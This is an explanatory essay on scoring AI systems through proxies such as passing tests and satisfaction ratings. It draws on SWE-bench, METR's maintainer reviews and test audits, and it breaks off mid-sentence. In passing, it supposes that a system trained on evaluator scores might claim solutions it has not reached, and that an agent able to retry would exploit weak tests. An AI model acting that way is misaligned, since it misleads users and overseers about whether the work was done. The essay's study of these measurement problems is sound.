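# Evaluating AI by proxy: passing tests, satisfied customers and the outcomes they stand for

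## What an evaluator measures when the outcome is out of reach

Developers measure how well an AI system does a task so they can compare systems, decide whether a new version is ready for release, and train the next one. But evaluators often have to score the work without being able to see the outcome developers care about. A software fix may look fine today and cause trouble in a month. A customer may end a chat with a support chatbot whether or not the problem was solved. So evaluators score something they can see, such as tests passed, a satisfaction rating, or a conversation that ended without a complaint.

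The *target* is the outcome that people want to know about or bring about. A *proxy* is an observable quantity that stands in for the target, and the *proxy gap* is the difference between what the proxy indicates and the actual state of the target. The *evaluator* is the whole procedure that turns an AI system's output into a score. It may use automated tests, a human rater, another AI model or a mixture of these. An *anchor* is a more trusted measurement that people use to check the evaluator.

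Suppose an AI agent changes a program to fix a bug. The target is a change that fixes the bug, breaks nothing else and serves the program's users. The proxy is whether a set of automated tests passes. The evaluator is those tests and the system that runs them. The anchor might be a careful review by someone who maintains the program.

Suppose an AI agent answers a customer's complaint about a bill. The target is a solved problem, and the proxy may be a rating or a verdict on the agent's reply. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) uses a similar support agent as a running example. The evaluator judges whether each sampled reply resolves the ticket correctly under company policy, while the outcome of interest is a resolution with no hand-off to a human and no renewed contact within seven days. This seven-day record is a decent anchor, but it can miss unsolved problems because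 a customer who gives up may not write again either.

### Why the target stays out of sight

The most obvious reason an outcome is out of reach is that it takes too long to observe. The seven-day window closes long after the developer wanted a score, and a hidden bug can take even longer to surface. Expert judgement is also expensive. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes screening the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents. The company worked with 93 software developers and collected three independent sets of labels for each of 1,699 tasks. That came to about 5,100 sets of labels just to check the tasks, before anyone graded an answer.

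In customer service, the customers often have the information that the evaluator lacks. Only some of them leave a rating, and they may differ from those who don't. Sending more surveys does not help much if the same people keep ignoring them.

Sometimes nobody has written down what counts as success. One SWE-bench task starts from a user's report that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignores one of a function's settings. The user wondered whether they had missed something, and the correct fix had not been settled when they filed the report. The maintainers later declared the setting obsolete and added a warning. The task's test requires the exact wording of that warning, which the maintainers arrived at in a discussion that the AI agent never sees. In OpenAI's review, annotators flagged 38.3% of the tasks as underspecified.

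People may also disagree about the target after someone has written it down. A chatbot that refuses to refund a non-refundable ticket has done its job according to the airline but failed according to the passenger. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) discuss "essentially contested" concepts, which have several, sometimes conflicting, meanings. Their main example is fairness, and they argue that disputes over which formula measures it are really disputes about values. Waiting longer or hiring more experts will not settle such disputes, so someone has to choose whose outcome counts and state that choice openly.

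### Grading code by running tests

The tasks in SWE-bench come from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Users file *issues*, which report a bug or ask for a feature. Programmers respond with proposed changes, called *pull requests*, and a project's maintainers merge the ones they accept. To build SWE-bench, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

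An AI system receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch, a file that lists edits. The grading program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the system has not seen:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place, so they check whether the issue is gone.
- Pass-to-pass tests succeeded all along and must go on succeeding, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else. A typical task has dozens of them; the median number of additional tests is 51.

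A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the benchmark score is the share of tasks resolved. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that under this protocol a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and a failure to produce a valid patch all count as failures. OpenAI screened the tasks to produce SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 meant to replace the original set.

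This evaluator observes how the code behaves on inputs someone thought to test. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, note that a patch can pass the tests and still introduce bugs they do not cover. They add that the screening favours issues with a clear description and an unambiguous solution, which working engineers often do not get. Tests can also reject correct patches, as with the scikit-learn warning, and later audits have quantified such defects.

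### Letting a model judge

No test suite exists for a conversation about a bill. A person can read the transcript, but reading thousands of them is slow and costly, so developers use a *model judge*, a language model that scores another system's output against written criteria. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early result that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that judges have known weaknesses, including sensitivity to the wording of the instructions and the position of an answer, but that most evaluation pipelines still treat their verdicts as the truth or apply only rough corrections.

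A judge also has only the transcript. It can check whether the agent promised a refund and whether policy allowed one, but not whether the money arrived.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They distinguish *reliability*, which means that repeated or independent measurements agree, from *construct validity*, which means that an instrument measures what it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach, who apply these ideas to computing, illustrate unreliability with the case of an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

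A measurement can be highly reliable without being valid. SWE-bench's tests run in a fixed software environment, so a test that requires an arbitrary phrase will require it every time. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* mentions two small model judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places reliability and validity on one scale, with agreement between very similar methods at the reliability end and agreement between very different methods at the validity end. On that view, agreement among several language models is closer to evidence of reliability. The results in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) fit this reading. Different judges tended to depart from the human vote on the same comparisons, and a majority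 vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge.

Construct validity is harder to establish because there may be nothing fully trustworthy to compare with. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, held that the question of construct validity arises whenever no criterion is "accepted as entirely adequate", and warned that a criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test it is supposed to check. They use the thermometer to show how an instrument can replace the criterion first used to check it. People first had reason to trust a column of mercury because it rose when things felt hotter, but it proved more consistent than touch and they stopped treating touch as the standard.

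A plausible proxy can fail this standard badly. Jacobs and Wallach describe American health-care models that choose patients for extra support by predicting their future costs, on the assumption that costs reflect needs. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, and only 18% of the patients whom one such model selected were Black. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that returned only empty responses succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. It outscored an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Some of the tasks request impossible changes, such as altering a non-refundable ticket, and an agent that does nothing passes them. Passing these tasks is therefore poor evidence that an agent knows the airline's rules.

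*Ranking validity* requires only that the evaluator put systems in the same order as the target does. That may be enough for a buyer choosing between two chatbots, even if both scores are too high. But accurate verdicts on single outputs do not guarantee a correct ranking. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* cites a comparison of 48 judge set-ups in which the quality of single verdicts and the quality of the resulting ranking could diverge.

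### False accepts, false rejects and the base rate

A pass/fail evaluator can pass an output that misses the target (a *false accept*) or fail one that meets it (a *false reject*). How much damage each error does depends on the *base rate*, the share of all outputs that meet the target.

Suppose system A produces 1,000 outputs, of which 40% are good, and an evaluator accepts 95% of the good outputs and 20% of the bad ones. The evaluator accepts 380 good outputs and 120 bad ones, so it reports a success rate of 50% instead of the true 40%, and 24% of the outputs it accepts are bad. If system A is given easier work, so that 80% of its 1,000 outputs are good, the same evaluator with the same error rates accepts 760 good outputs and 40 bad ones, and only 5% of the accepted outputs are bad.

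| Case (1,000 outputs) | Good outputs | Good and accepted | Bad and accepted | Reported success | Bad share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, harder work | 400 | 380 | 120 | 50% | 24% |
| System A, easier work | 800 | 760 | 40 | 80% | 5% |
| System B, harder work | 380 | 361 | 248 | 60.9% | 41% |

On the easier work the reported rate happens to be exactly right, because 40 false accepts cancel 40 false rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relation. Let θ be the true share of good outputs, q₁ the share of good outputs that the evaluator accepts and q₀ the share of bad outputs that it rejects. Then, on average,

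reported success = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × θ + (1 − q₀).

With the numbers above, this is 0.75 × θ + 0.20. The evaluator overestimates θ when it is below 80% and underestimates it when it is above. If a labelled sample supplies the two error rates, one can estimate θ by solving the formula for it.

The formula also shows that errors can leave a ranking unchanged when the evaluator makes them at the same rates on both systems. Suppose 38% of system B's outputs on the harder work are good, compared with 40% of A's. B then scores 48.5% and A scores 50%. A still ranks first, although the measured gap is 1.5 points and the true gap is two.

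If the evaluator accepts 40% of B's bad outputs instead of 20%, B passes 361 good outputs and 248 bad ones, scores about 61%, and overtakes the better system by almost eleven points. This could happen if B writes fluent replies that claim a solution whether or not there is one, which training on the evaluator's scores could encourage. Any false-accept rate above about 22.4% for B, against 20% for A, would have put B ahead. An evaluator can be wrong quite often and still rank systems correctly if its error rates are the same for all of them, but unequal error rates can reverse the order.

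Schultzberg reaches the same conclusion with a much better judge, one that recognises 90% of good outputs and 95% of bad ones. A new version of a product raises the actual share of good outputs from 63% to 65%, but the judge recognises only 87% of the new version's good outputs. As a result, the measured share falls by 0.25 percentage points. Adding more test cases makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

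Direct evidence shows that judges do err unequally. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions with known answers and used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger models. This happens because models share mistakes, and a judge marks a mistake it shares as correct. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen at random. Grading support transcripts against a written rubric is a less crude method, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors against true answers separately for each model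 it grades, which applies whatever the size of the effect.

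## Code that passes its tests but would not be merged

A maintainer reviewing a patch checks whether it follows the project's conventions, whether other programmers can read it, and whether it damages anything that SWE-bench's tests do not cover. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, used such reviews as a standard for judging the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would merge roughly half of the test-passing patches into a project's main version, after an adjustment for how strict the reviewers were.

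### Asking the maintainers

METR recruited four active maintainers by email, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a tool that generates documentation) and one from pytest (a framework for testing Python code). SWE-bench Verified includes 12 projects, of which these are three, and the sample covers 95 of its 500 issues. The AI patches came from runs that Epoch AI, another research organisation, had already done with five models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude. The models passed the tests about as often on these 95 issues as on all 500, so the sample is probably not unusually hard or easy.

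The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches and 47 original fixes by human programmers. METR uploaded the patches to private copies of the projects, restored to their historical state, and did not tell the maintainers where any patch came from. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes. They also named the main problem with each patch they rejected and estimated how far every patch had got towards being mergeable.

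METR's review differed from an ordinary one in two ways. Maintainers normally see the results of continuous integration, automated checks run on every proposed change. These checks could not run on the old code, so METR told the reviewers that the patches had passed a test-based grader. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones. That exception favours the AI patches, since a real project could reject a fix that lacks tests.

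### Dividing by the human acceptance rate

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their own projects had merged all of them. A model's raw acceptance rate therefore understates how its patches compare with ones that were merged. To adjust for this, METR divides each model's rate by 68%, so if the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, METR reports 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because the human patches all pass the tests.

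Averaged over the five models, the normalised acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score. The standard error, which indicates how much a figure would vary from sample to sample, was 2.7 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Without the division, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the patches passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the division. Among patches that passed the tests, the acceptance rate was about 39% before the division and 58% after it.

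The division is a special case of the formula that Lee and colleagues give for a judge that makes mistakes. Suppose the maintainers accept 68% of good patches and never accept a bad one. Then q₁ is 0.68, q₀ is 1, and the formula shrinks to

reported acceptance = 0.68 × θ,

where θ is the true share of good patches. But reviewers who turn away good patches probably let some bad ones through as well. If they accept one bad patch in ten, the share of good patches among those that pass the tests is about 51%, not 58%. To that extent the division flatters the models.

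METR also calculates its error margins as if the 68% human acceptance rate were exact, though it is based on only 47 patches. Sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the normalised gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. The gap would close only if the human rate were as low as 39%, so the existence of a gap is much more certain than its size.

### Why the reviewers turned down human patches

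How to read the normalised figure depends on why the maintainers rejected a third of the human patches. METR attributes the rejections mostly to noise. The maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to mergeable on average, and rated about 85% of them at 80% or more. Many of the rejections were apparently over finishing touches that another maintainer might not have insisted on. If so, the division is about right, apart from the problem of bad patches being accepted.

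METR ran a check to remove the effect of these finishing touches, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. That is a fairly low bar given how the human patches did. The models' scores were still roughly half of their test scores, so maintainers' pickiness about finishing touches cannot account for most of the gap.

The issues are old, so the projects' standards may also have changed, and a patch that was acceptable then may break the rules now. The agents started from the same old code and could copy its old conventions, so the division still compares them fairly with the human programmers of the time. But if standards have changed, the maintainers were right to reject the human patches, and the raw figure of 23% is a better estimate than 33% of how many of these patches a project would accept today.

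A third possibility is that reviewers lacked context. Human patches often contain choices that the author and the maintainers had settled in discussion, like the wording of the scikit-learn warning, and a reviewer who does not know or remember the discussion may object to them. This would hurt human patches more than AI ones, making the 68% too low and the models' normalised scores too high. However, the human fixes became part of the projects, as METR acknowledges, so a maintainer might recognise one and approve it for that reason, which would have the opposite effect. AI-written code also has patterns that can identify it.

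A second review of the same human patches would have helped. Another maintainer would accept many of the rejected patches if the rejections were noise, but would tend to reject them too if standards had changed. Scikit-learn had two maintainers in the study, but METR split the patches between them at random instead of giving both the same ones.

### What the maintainers objected to

METR sorted the rejections of test-passing patches by main reason. Some patches had poor code quality, which includes verbose code and disregard for the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code. The most serious category was failure of core functionality, where a patch did not properly fix the issue or had bugs of its own.

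Simon Ritter of Azul, which makes a Java platform, discussed these results in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026). He attributed the code-quality rejections mostly to the maintainers' subjectivity. He is partly right, as the reception of the human patches shows, but the normalisation already allows for reviewers' taste. Taste also does little to explain why maintainers would reject a patch that leaves the bug in place.

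The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a much higher pass rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more core failures among its test-passing patches. Claude 4 Opus barely improved on the pass rate, but many of its patches failed only on code quality, where the older model's patches had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

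METR also converted the results into *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Test-passing patches reviewed | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
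| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last with the oldest model by the maintainers' decisions. Rankings change like this when an evaluator accepts bad outputs more readily from one system than from another. The individual horizons are uncertain, though, because SWE-bench Verified's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate. A difference of a few minutes between two models therefore means little. METR is confident only that the tests greatly overstate the horizons, by about seven times for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of that gap may come from strict reviewing, since METR describes fitting the curves to the merge decisions and mentions no adjustment for the human baseline.

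### Weak evidence that the gap is growing

METR fitted straight lines to the five models' scores by release date. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than normalised acceptance rates. With a standard error of 5.5, this difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. It also depends heavily on which data are included. Without GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark when it came out, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap grew by more than 20 points a year in Sphinx and pytest but shrank by 12 in scikit-learn. METR calls the results only weak evidence that acceptance rates are rising more slowly than test scores.

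Even if the gap is growing, test-passing patches may not be getting worse. If maintainers always accept half of the patches that pass, a rise in the test score from 40% to 60% widens the gap from 20 points to 30.

Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* concludes from the same five acceptance rates that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. It predicts each model's rate from the other four, and a flat line does slightly better than a rising one, with average squared errors of 0.0100 and 0.0129. But those errors correspond to typical misses of about 10 and 11 percentage points, and each prediction rests on only four models, which is too little data to establish either a plateau or a growing gap.

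### Failed tests and first drafts

For its main results, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, which is wrong whenever a valid fix fails them. To test this assumption, maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches covering 27 issues, and METR found a valid fix that had been wrongly failed on only one issue (3.7%). Correcting for that rate barely changed the results. But the sample was small and not random, since the patches came from a pilot and a later check. One case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. If maintainers would have accepted 19% of all failing patches, the normalised gap would be about 12 points, half of what METR reports.

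The lack of continuous integration could have biased the results in either direction. Without test results, a maintainer may miss a breakage or may reject a patch over a doubt that a quick run would have settled. METR did check whether maintainers grew harsher or more lenient as they reviewed several patches for the same issue, and found no sign of this.

The comparison with humans is also uneven, because each agent had one attempt, while the merged human fixes had usually been revised after a maintainer commented on them. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the code-quality problems, and it does not claim that the agents are incapable of writing mergeable code. A team that sends patches back for correction would probably merge more of them, but its reviewers would spend more time.

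### The 2025 study and newer models

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis. The agent passed all of the original programmer's tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests and found none ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one did not implement the core function correctly.

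The reviewers estimated that fixing the four would take an average of 26 minutes each. The original programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task, so code that failed review could still have most of the work done, which a yes-or-no verdict on merging doesn't show. The estimates are very rough, and METR's staff did not maintain the projects and knew who had written the code.

The two studies are hard to compare directly. The human fixes averaged more than 500 changed lines in the 2025 study and about 17 in the 2026 study. The 2025 reviewers also counted missing tests as a fault, while the 2026 reviewers did not. All four test-passing pull requests in the 2025 study had that fault, so waiving it may have raised the 2026 acceptance rates considerably.

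The newest model in METR's blind review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the review with models released in 2026. The closest later work is FrontierCode, a benchmark that the AI company Cognition published in June 2026. It grades patches against criteria that maintainers wrote. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on its hardest subset, according to the software vendor Hyrax (2026). FrontierCode's tasks and grading differ too much from METR's for this score to confirm or contradict METR's result.

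The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of METR's researchers on the study, expects progress to overtake its findings. He argues that if capabilities double every three to six months, even a tenfold shortfall closes quickly. At that pace, the maintainers' horizon for a new model would reach Claude Sonnet 4.5's test-based horizon within about a year and a half, but test-based horizons would also have risen by then. Faster progress makes the agents more useful but doesn't necessarily make the tests a better proxy, so the tests need to be checked again for each new generation of models.

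### Merging as a proxy for users' needs

Maintainer review is a better guide than the tests, but a merge is still only a proxy for what users care about, which is whether the software works. In real projects, the decision to merge also depends on things unrelated to the patch. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 353 rejected pull requests by coding agents. Only 35.7% had clearly failed on technical grounds. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as being a duplicate or being superseded by another change, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. Of 364 merged pull requests, 15.4% had needed feedback or edits from a reviewer. METR's hypothetical reviews avoid most of these complications, but its reviewers did not have to maintain the code they accepted.

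Maintainers can also merge a change that does not do what it promises. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 attempts by coding agents to make software faster. One, for the scheduling software Cal.com, came with a claim that a function now took 70 milliseconds instead of six seconds. A maintainer merged it after 1.1 hours, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

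Qi and colleagues repeated the measurements for 30 merged fixes from their collection. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement by the researchers' criterion, three delivered less, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that no test covered. The sample is small, and the researchers had picked merged fixes that changed a test, so the proportions may not hold for agents' fixes in general.

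In the wider collection, projects with little record of merging an agent's other pull requests accepted about a third of the fixes, while those with a strong record accepted 84%. The researchers found no such difference by kind of problem or by the tests and measurements that came with a fix. A raw merge rate is therefore a poor way to compare two agents that work in different projects, though these results do not prove that maintainers were judging by reputation.

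Evidence on what happens after a merge is mixed. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code in 182 projects for up to 13 months. Overall, programmers changed or removed agents' lines about as often as human-written ones, but they changed agents' lines to fix bugs at a 45% higher rate. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and counted how often projects reverted them (undid the whole change). Projects reverted pull requests by OpenAI's Codex at about half the human rate and those by Devin, another coding agent, at about 1.3 times that rate. The other three agents did not differ detectably from humans. The two results are compatible because a change can need several small repairs without anyone wanting to undo it.

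Both studies rely on someone noticing a fault and acting on it. A user who hits a bug may report it, work around it or switch to other software, and only the report is likely to lead to a fix that researchers can count. Maintainers and users can also want different things. A user whose program crashes would gladly take an ugly patch that stops the crash, but the maintainer, who has to keep the code working for years, may have good reason to refuse it.

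## Audits of the tests themselves

Maintainers reject patches over style as well as function, so their decisions do not show how often SWE-bench's tests misjudge whether the code works. Researchers audit the tests to measure this. They look for false accepts by searching for inputs on which a program misbehaves even though its patch passed. They look for false rejects by checking whether a correct patch could have passed the tasks that agents keep failing. Each method tends to miss the errors the other finds, so the percentage an audit reports usually covers only part of a benchmark's error.

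### Running the tests that SWE-bench leaves out

SWE-bench grades a patch by running only the test files that the human programmer changed along with the original fix, so it can miss damage that the project's other tests would catch. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of these other tests on 877 patches by three coding agents. Every patch had passed on SWE-bench Verified, but 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the human fix passed. They ignored tests of coding conventions and tests whose results varied when run 20 times on the human fix. Counting the 68 patches as failures lowers the agents' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

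One of these patches, for the web framework Django, wrote session data in an older format, as the issue asked, but Django's existing function for reading that format could not handle the result. A benchmark could easily prevent false accepts like this one, because the project already has a test that catches them.

### Comparing patches with the human fix

A patch can pass all of a project's tests and still be wrong, so Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff. It shows a language model the AI patch and the reference patch and asks for a test that one passes and the other fails. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on both versions and keeps it only if one version passes every time and the other fails at least once. It found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%).

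An AI patch that behaves differently from the human fix is not always wrong. A user of SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, complained that creating a point under a certain setting raised an error about imaginary coordinates when there were none. An AI patch skipped the check under that setting, which is wrong because SymPy would then accept points that do have imaginary coordinates. A user of Matplotlib, a plotting library, got an error when saving a figure object. An AI patch and the human fix both removed the error, but after the figure is reloaded, one of its attributes is empty with the AI patch and still accessible with the human fix. The issue does not specify which behaviour is right.

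The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. They estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches are wrong, and that this inflates the agents' scores by about six points. The estimate extrapolates from the inspected patches, adds wrong patches that only the developers' tests had caught, and counts every undecided patch as correct. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the share would be about 31%. More tests would not narrow this range much, because someone would first have to decide what the program should do.

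### Writing harder tests

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write extra tests for each task and ran them on both the human fix and the AI patches. Where the results differed, two of the researchers examined the patches and decided whether the original tests had been too weak. One task from the original SWE-bench is to make Seaborn, another plotting library, handle missing data when it fits a curve. The original test covers only the case where both x and y have missing values. One AI patch passed that test but raised an error on a new one in which only x has a missing value.

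UTBoost exposed weak tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. Agents had produced 584 passing patches for those 26 tasks, and the new tests showed that 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. That rate applies only to the tasks found to have weak tests, not to the whole benchmark. A later study applied UTBoost's tests to 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents across all the tasks, and the tests rejected 105, or about 1%.

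Yu and colleagues also found faults in the program that SWE-bench uses to extract the names of passed tests from a log. When a Django entry ran over two lines, the program recorded a comment such as "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Errors of this kind, which better tests would not have prevented, affected 54.2% of the Verified tasks. With a corrected program, they found 79 wrong patches that SWE-bench had counted as passing.

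The later study was Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, who attacked the tests more aggressively. They worked in two stages:

- GPT-5 writes new tests and loosens any that depend on details of the human fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. An analysis of the code then finds lines that are connected to the fix but that no test runs, and GPT-5 writes tests for those lines.
- GPT-5 writes *mutants*, which are variations on the human fix that still pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each mutant behaves like the human fix. If a faulty mutant passes the new tests, GPT-5 adds a test to catch it. If a sound mutant fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

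The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved the agent to fifth place. All 30 agents changed rank, but the old and new orders were still fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (1 would mean an identical order). The top five had started within 2.4 points of each other, so even modest differences in their numbers of wrongly accepted patches could reorder them.

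But strengthened tests can also reject good patches. The SWE-ABS researchers checked their tests by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required behaviour specific to the human fix. They corrected these tests before reporting the 19.8% rejection rate. Even so, almost a quarter of the rejections came from those 53 tasks, and excluding them lowers the rate to 15.2%.

Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. One Django task involves passing a database password to another program. The human fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five AI patches did not, and the original tests missed this because they included only passwords that were already text. Whether Django should accept a number as a password here is a question about requirements, like the one that left Wang and colleagues undecided about 51 patches. The SWE-ABS researchers classified 100 rejected patches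 by type of error, mostly faulty logic (47) or an incomplete fix (35), and had no category for patches whose correctness was unclear. This may explain part of the difference between 11% and 20%, though the two studies also examined different agents.

METR's maintainers turned down a much larger share of passing patches than even 20%, partly because they also objected to style. These rates come from agents that submitted one patch per task. An agent that could keep trying until a patch passed would exploit weak tests more often.

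### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests enforced details that a correct patch did not need. One task is to change Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, so that its diagrams show type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error.

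Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description left out. In one SymPy task, the human programmer had fixed three issues in the same function and written tests for all three, but the task description covered only one. Agents often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI chose because o3, a strong model, often failed them. The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of all 500. The audit did not cover the other 362. False rejects are probably rarer among those, since o3 solved them reliably, but tests that accept bad patches are more likely to be found there. The share of tasks with some fault could therefore be well above 16%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% for the benchmark's error rate, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

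METR had found a valid fix that failed the tests on only one of the 27 issues it checked. This is compatible with OpenAI's result because METR counted correct patches that failed, while OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could fail a correct patch. An agent that fails a faulty task may have written a bad patch anyway.

The faults matter most when scores are high. If no agent could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so the leading agents may have had little room to raise their scores by writing better code.

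### The replacement benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks in several programming languages. But Pro's tests were no better. When Yu and colleagues applied SWE-ABS to 150 Pro tasks, the agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents that could run the tests and search the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged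 task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI concludes that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

The audit sorted the faults into four types. Tasks described above, from the original SWE-bench and Verified, supply examples of the first three, and Pro supplies one of the last:

- *Overly strict tests* insist on details that the prompt does not specify, such as the function name in the Pylint task.
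- *Underspecified prompts* omit requirements that the tests enforce, such as the two missing issues in the SymPy task.
- *Low-coverage tests* check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass, as in the Seaborn task.
- *Misleading prompts* point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. One task comes from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Its tests expect the operator "is not one of" to return false for the number 3 and a list that does not contain 3, so a correct implementation fails.

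Low coverage leads to false accepts, while the other faults mostly lead to false rejects. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of Pro's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review, so the estimated balance between the two kinds of error depends on who reviews the tasks.

Only the 286 flagged tasks received the deeper review, so dividing 200 or 249 by 731 assumes that the other 445 are sound. If one in ten of those were also broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to about 40%. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which help to reveal tests that reject good patches but are less likely to expose tests that accept bad ones.

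OpenAI also reports that "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task. The filter may have been very accurate, or the engineers may have expected to find faults in tasks already under suspicion. Mixing in a random sample of unflagged tasks would have tested both possibilities and shown how many broken tasks the filter missed.

### What a score of 80.3% can mean

The best models' pass rate on the 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if about 30% of the tasks are broken, agents can score above 70% because they can pass many of the broken ones. Low-coverage tests are easier to pass than they should be, and an agent may guess or already know the function name that a strict test requires.

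A score of 80.3% is about 587 passes, and one of 23.3% is about 170. Simple counting then limits how well the models can have done on the sound tasks:

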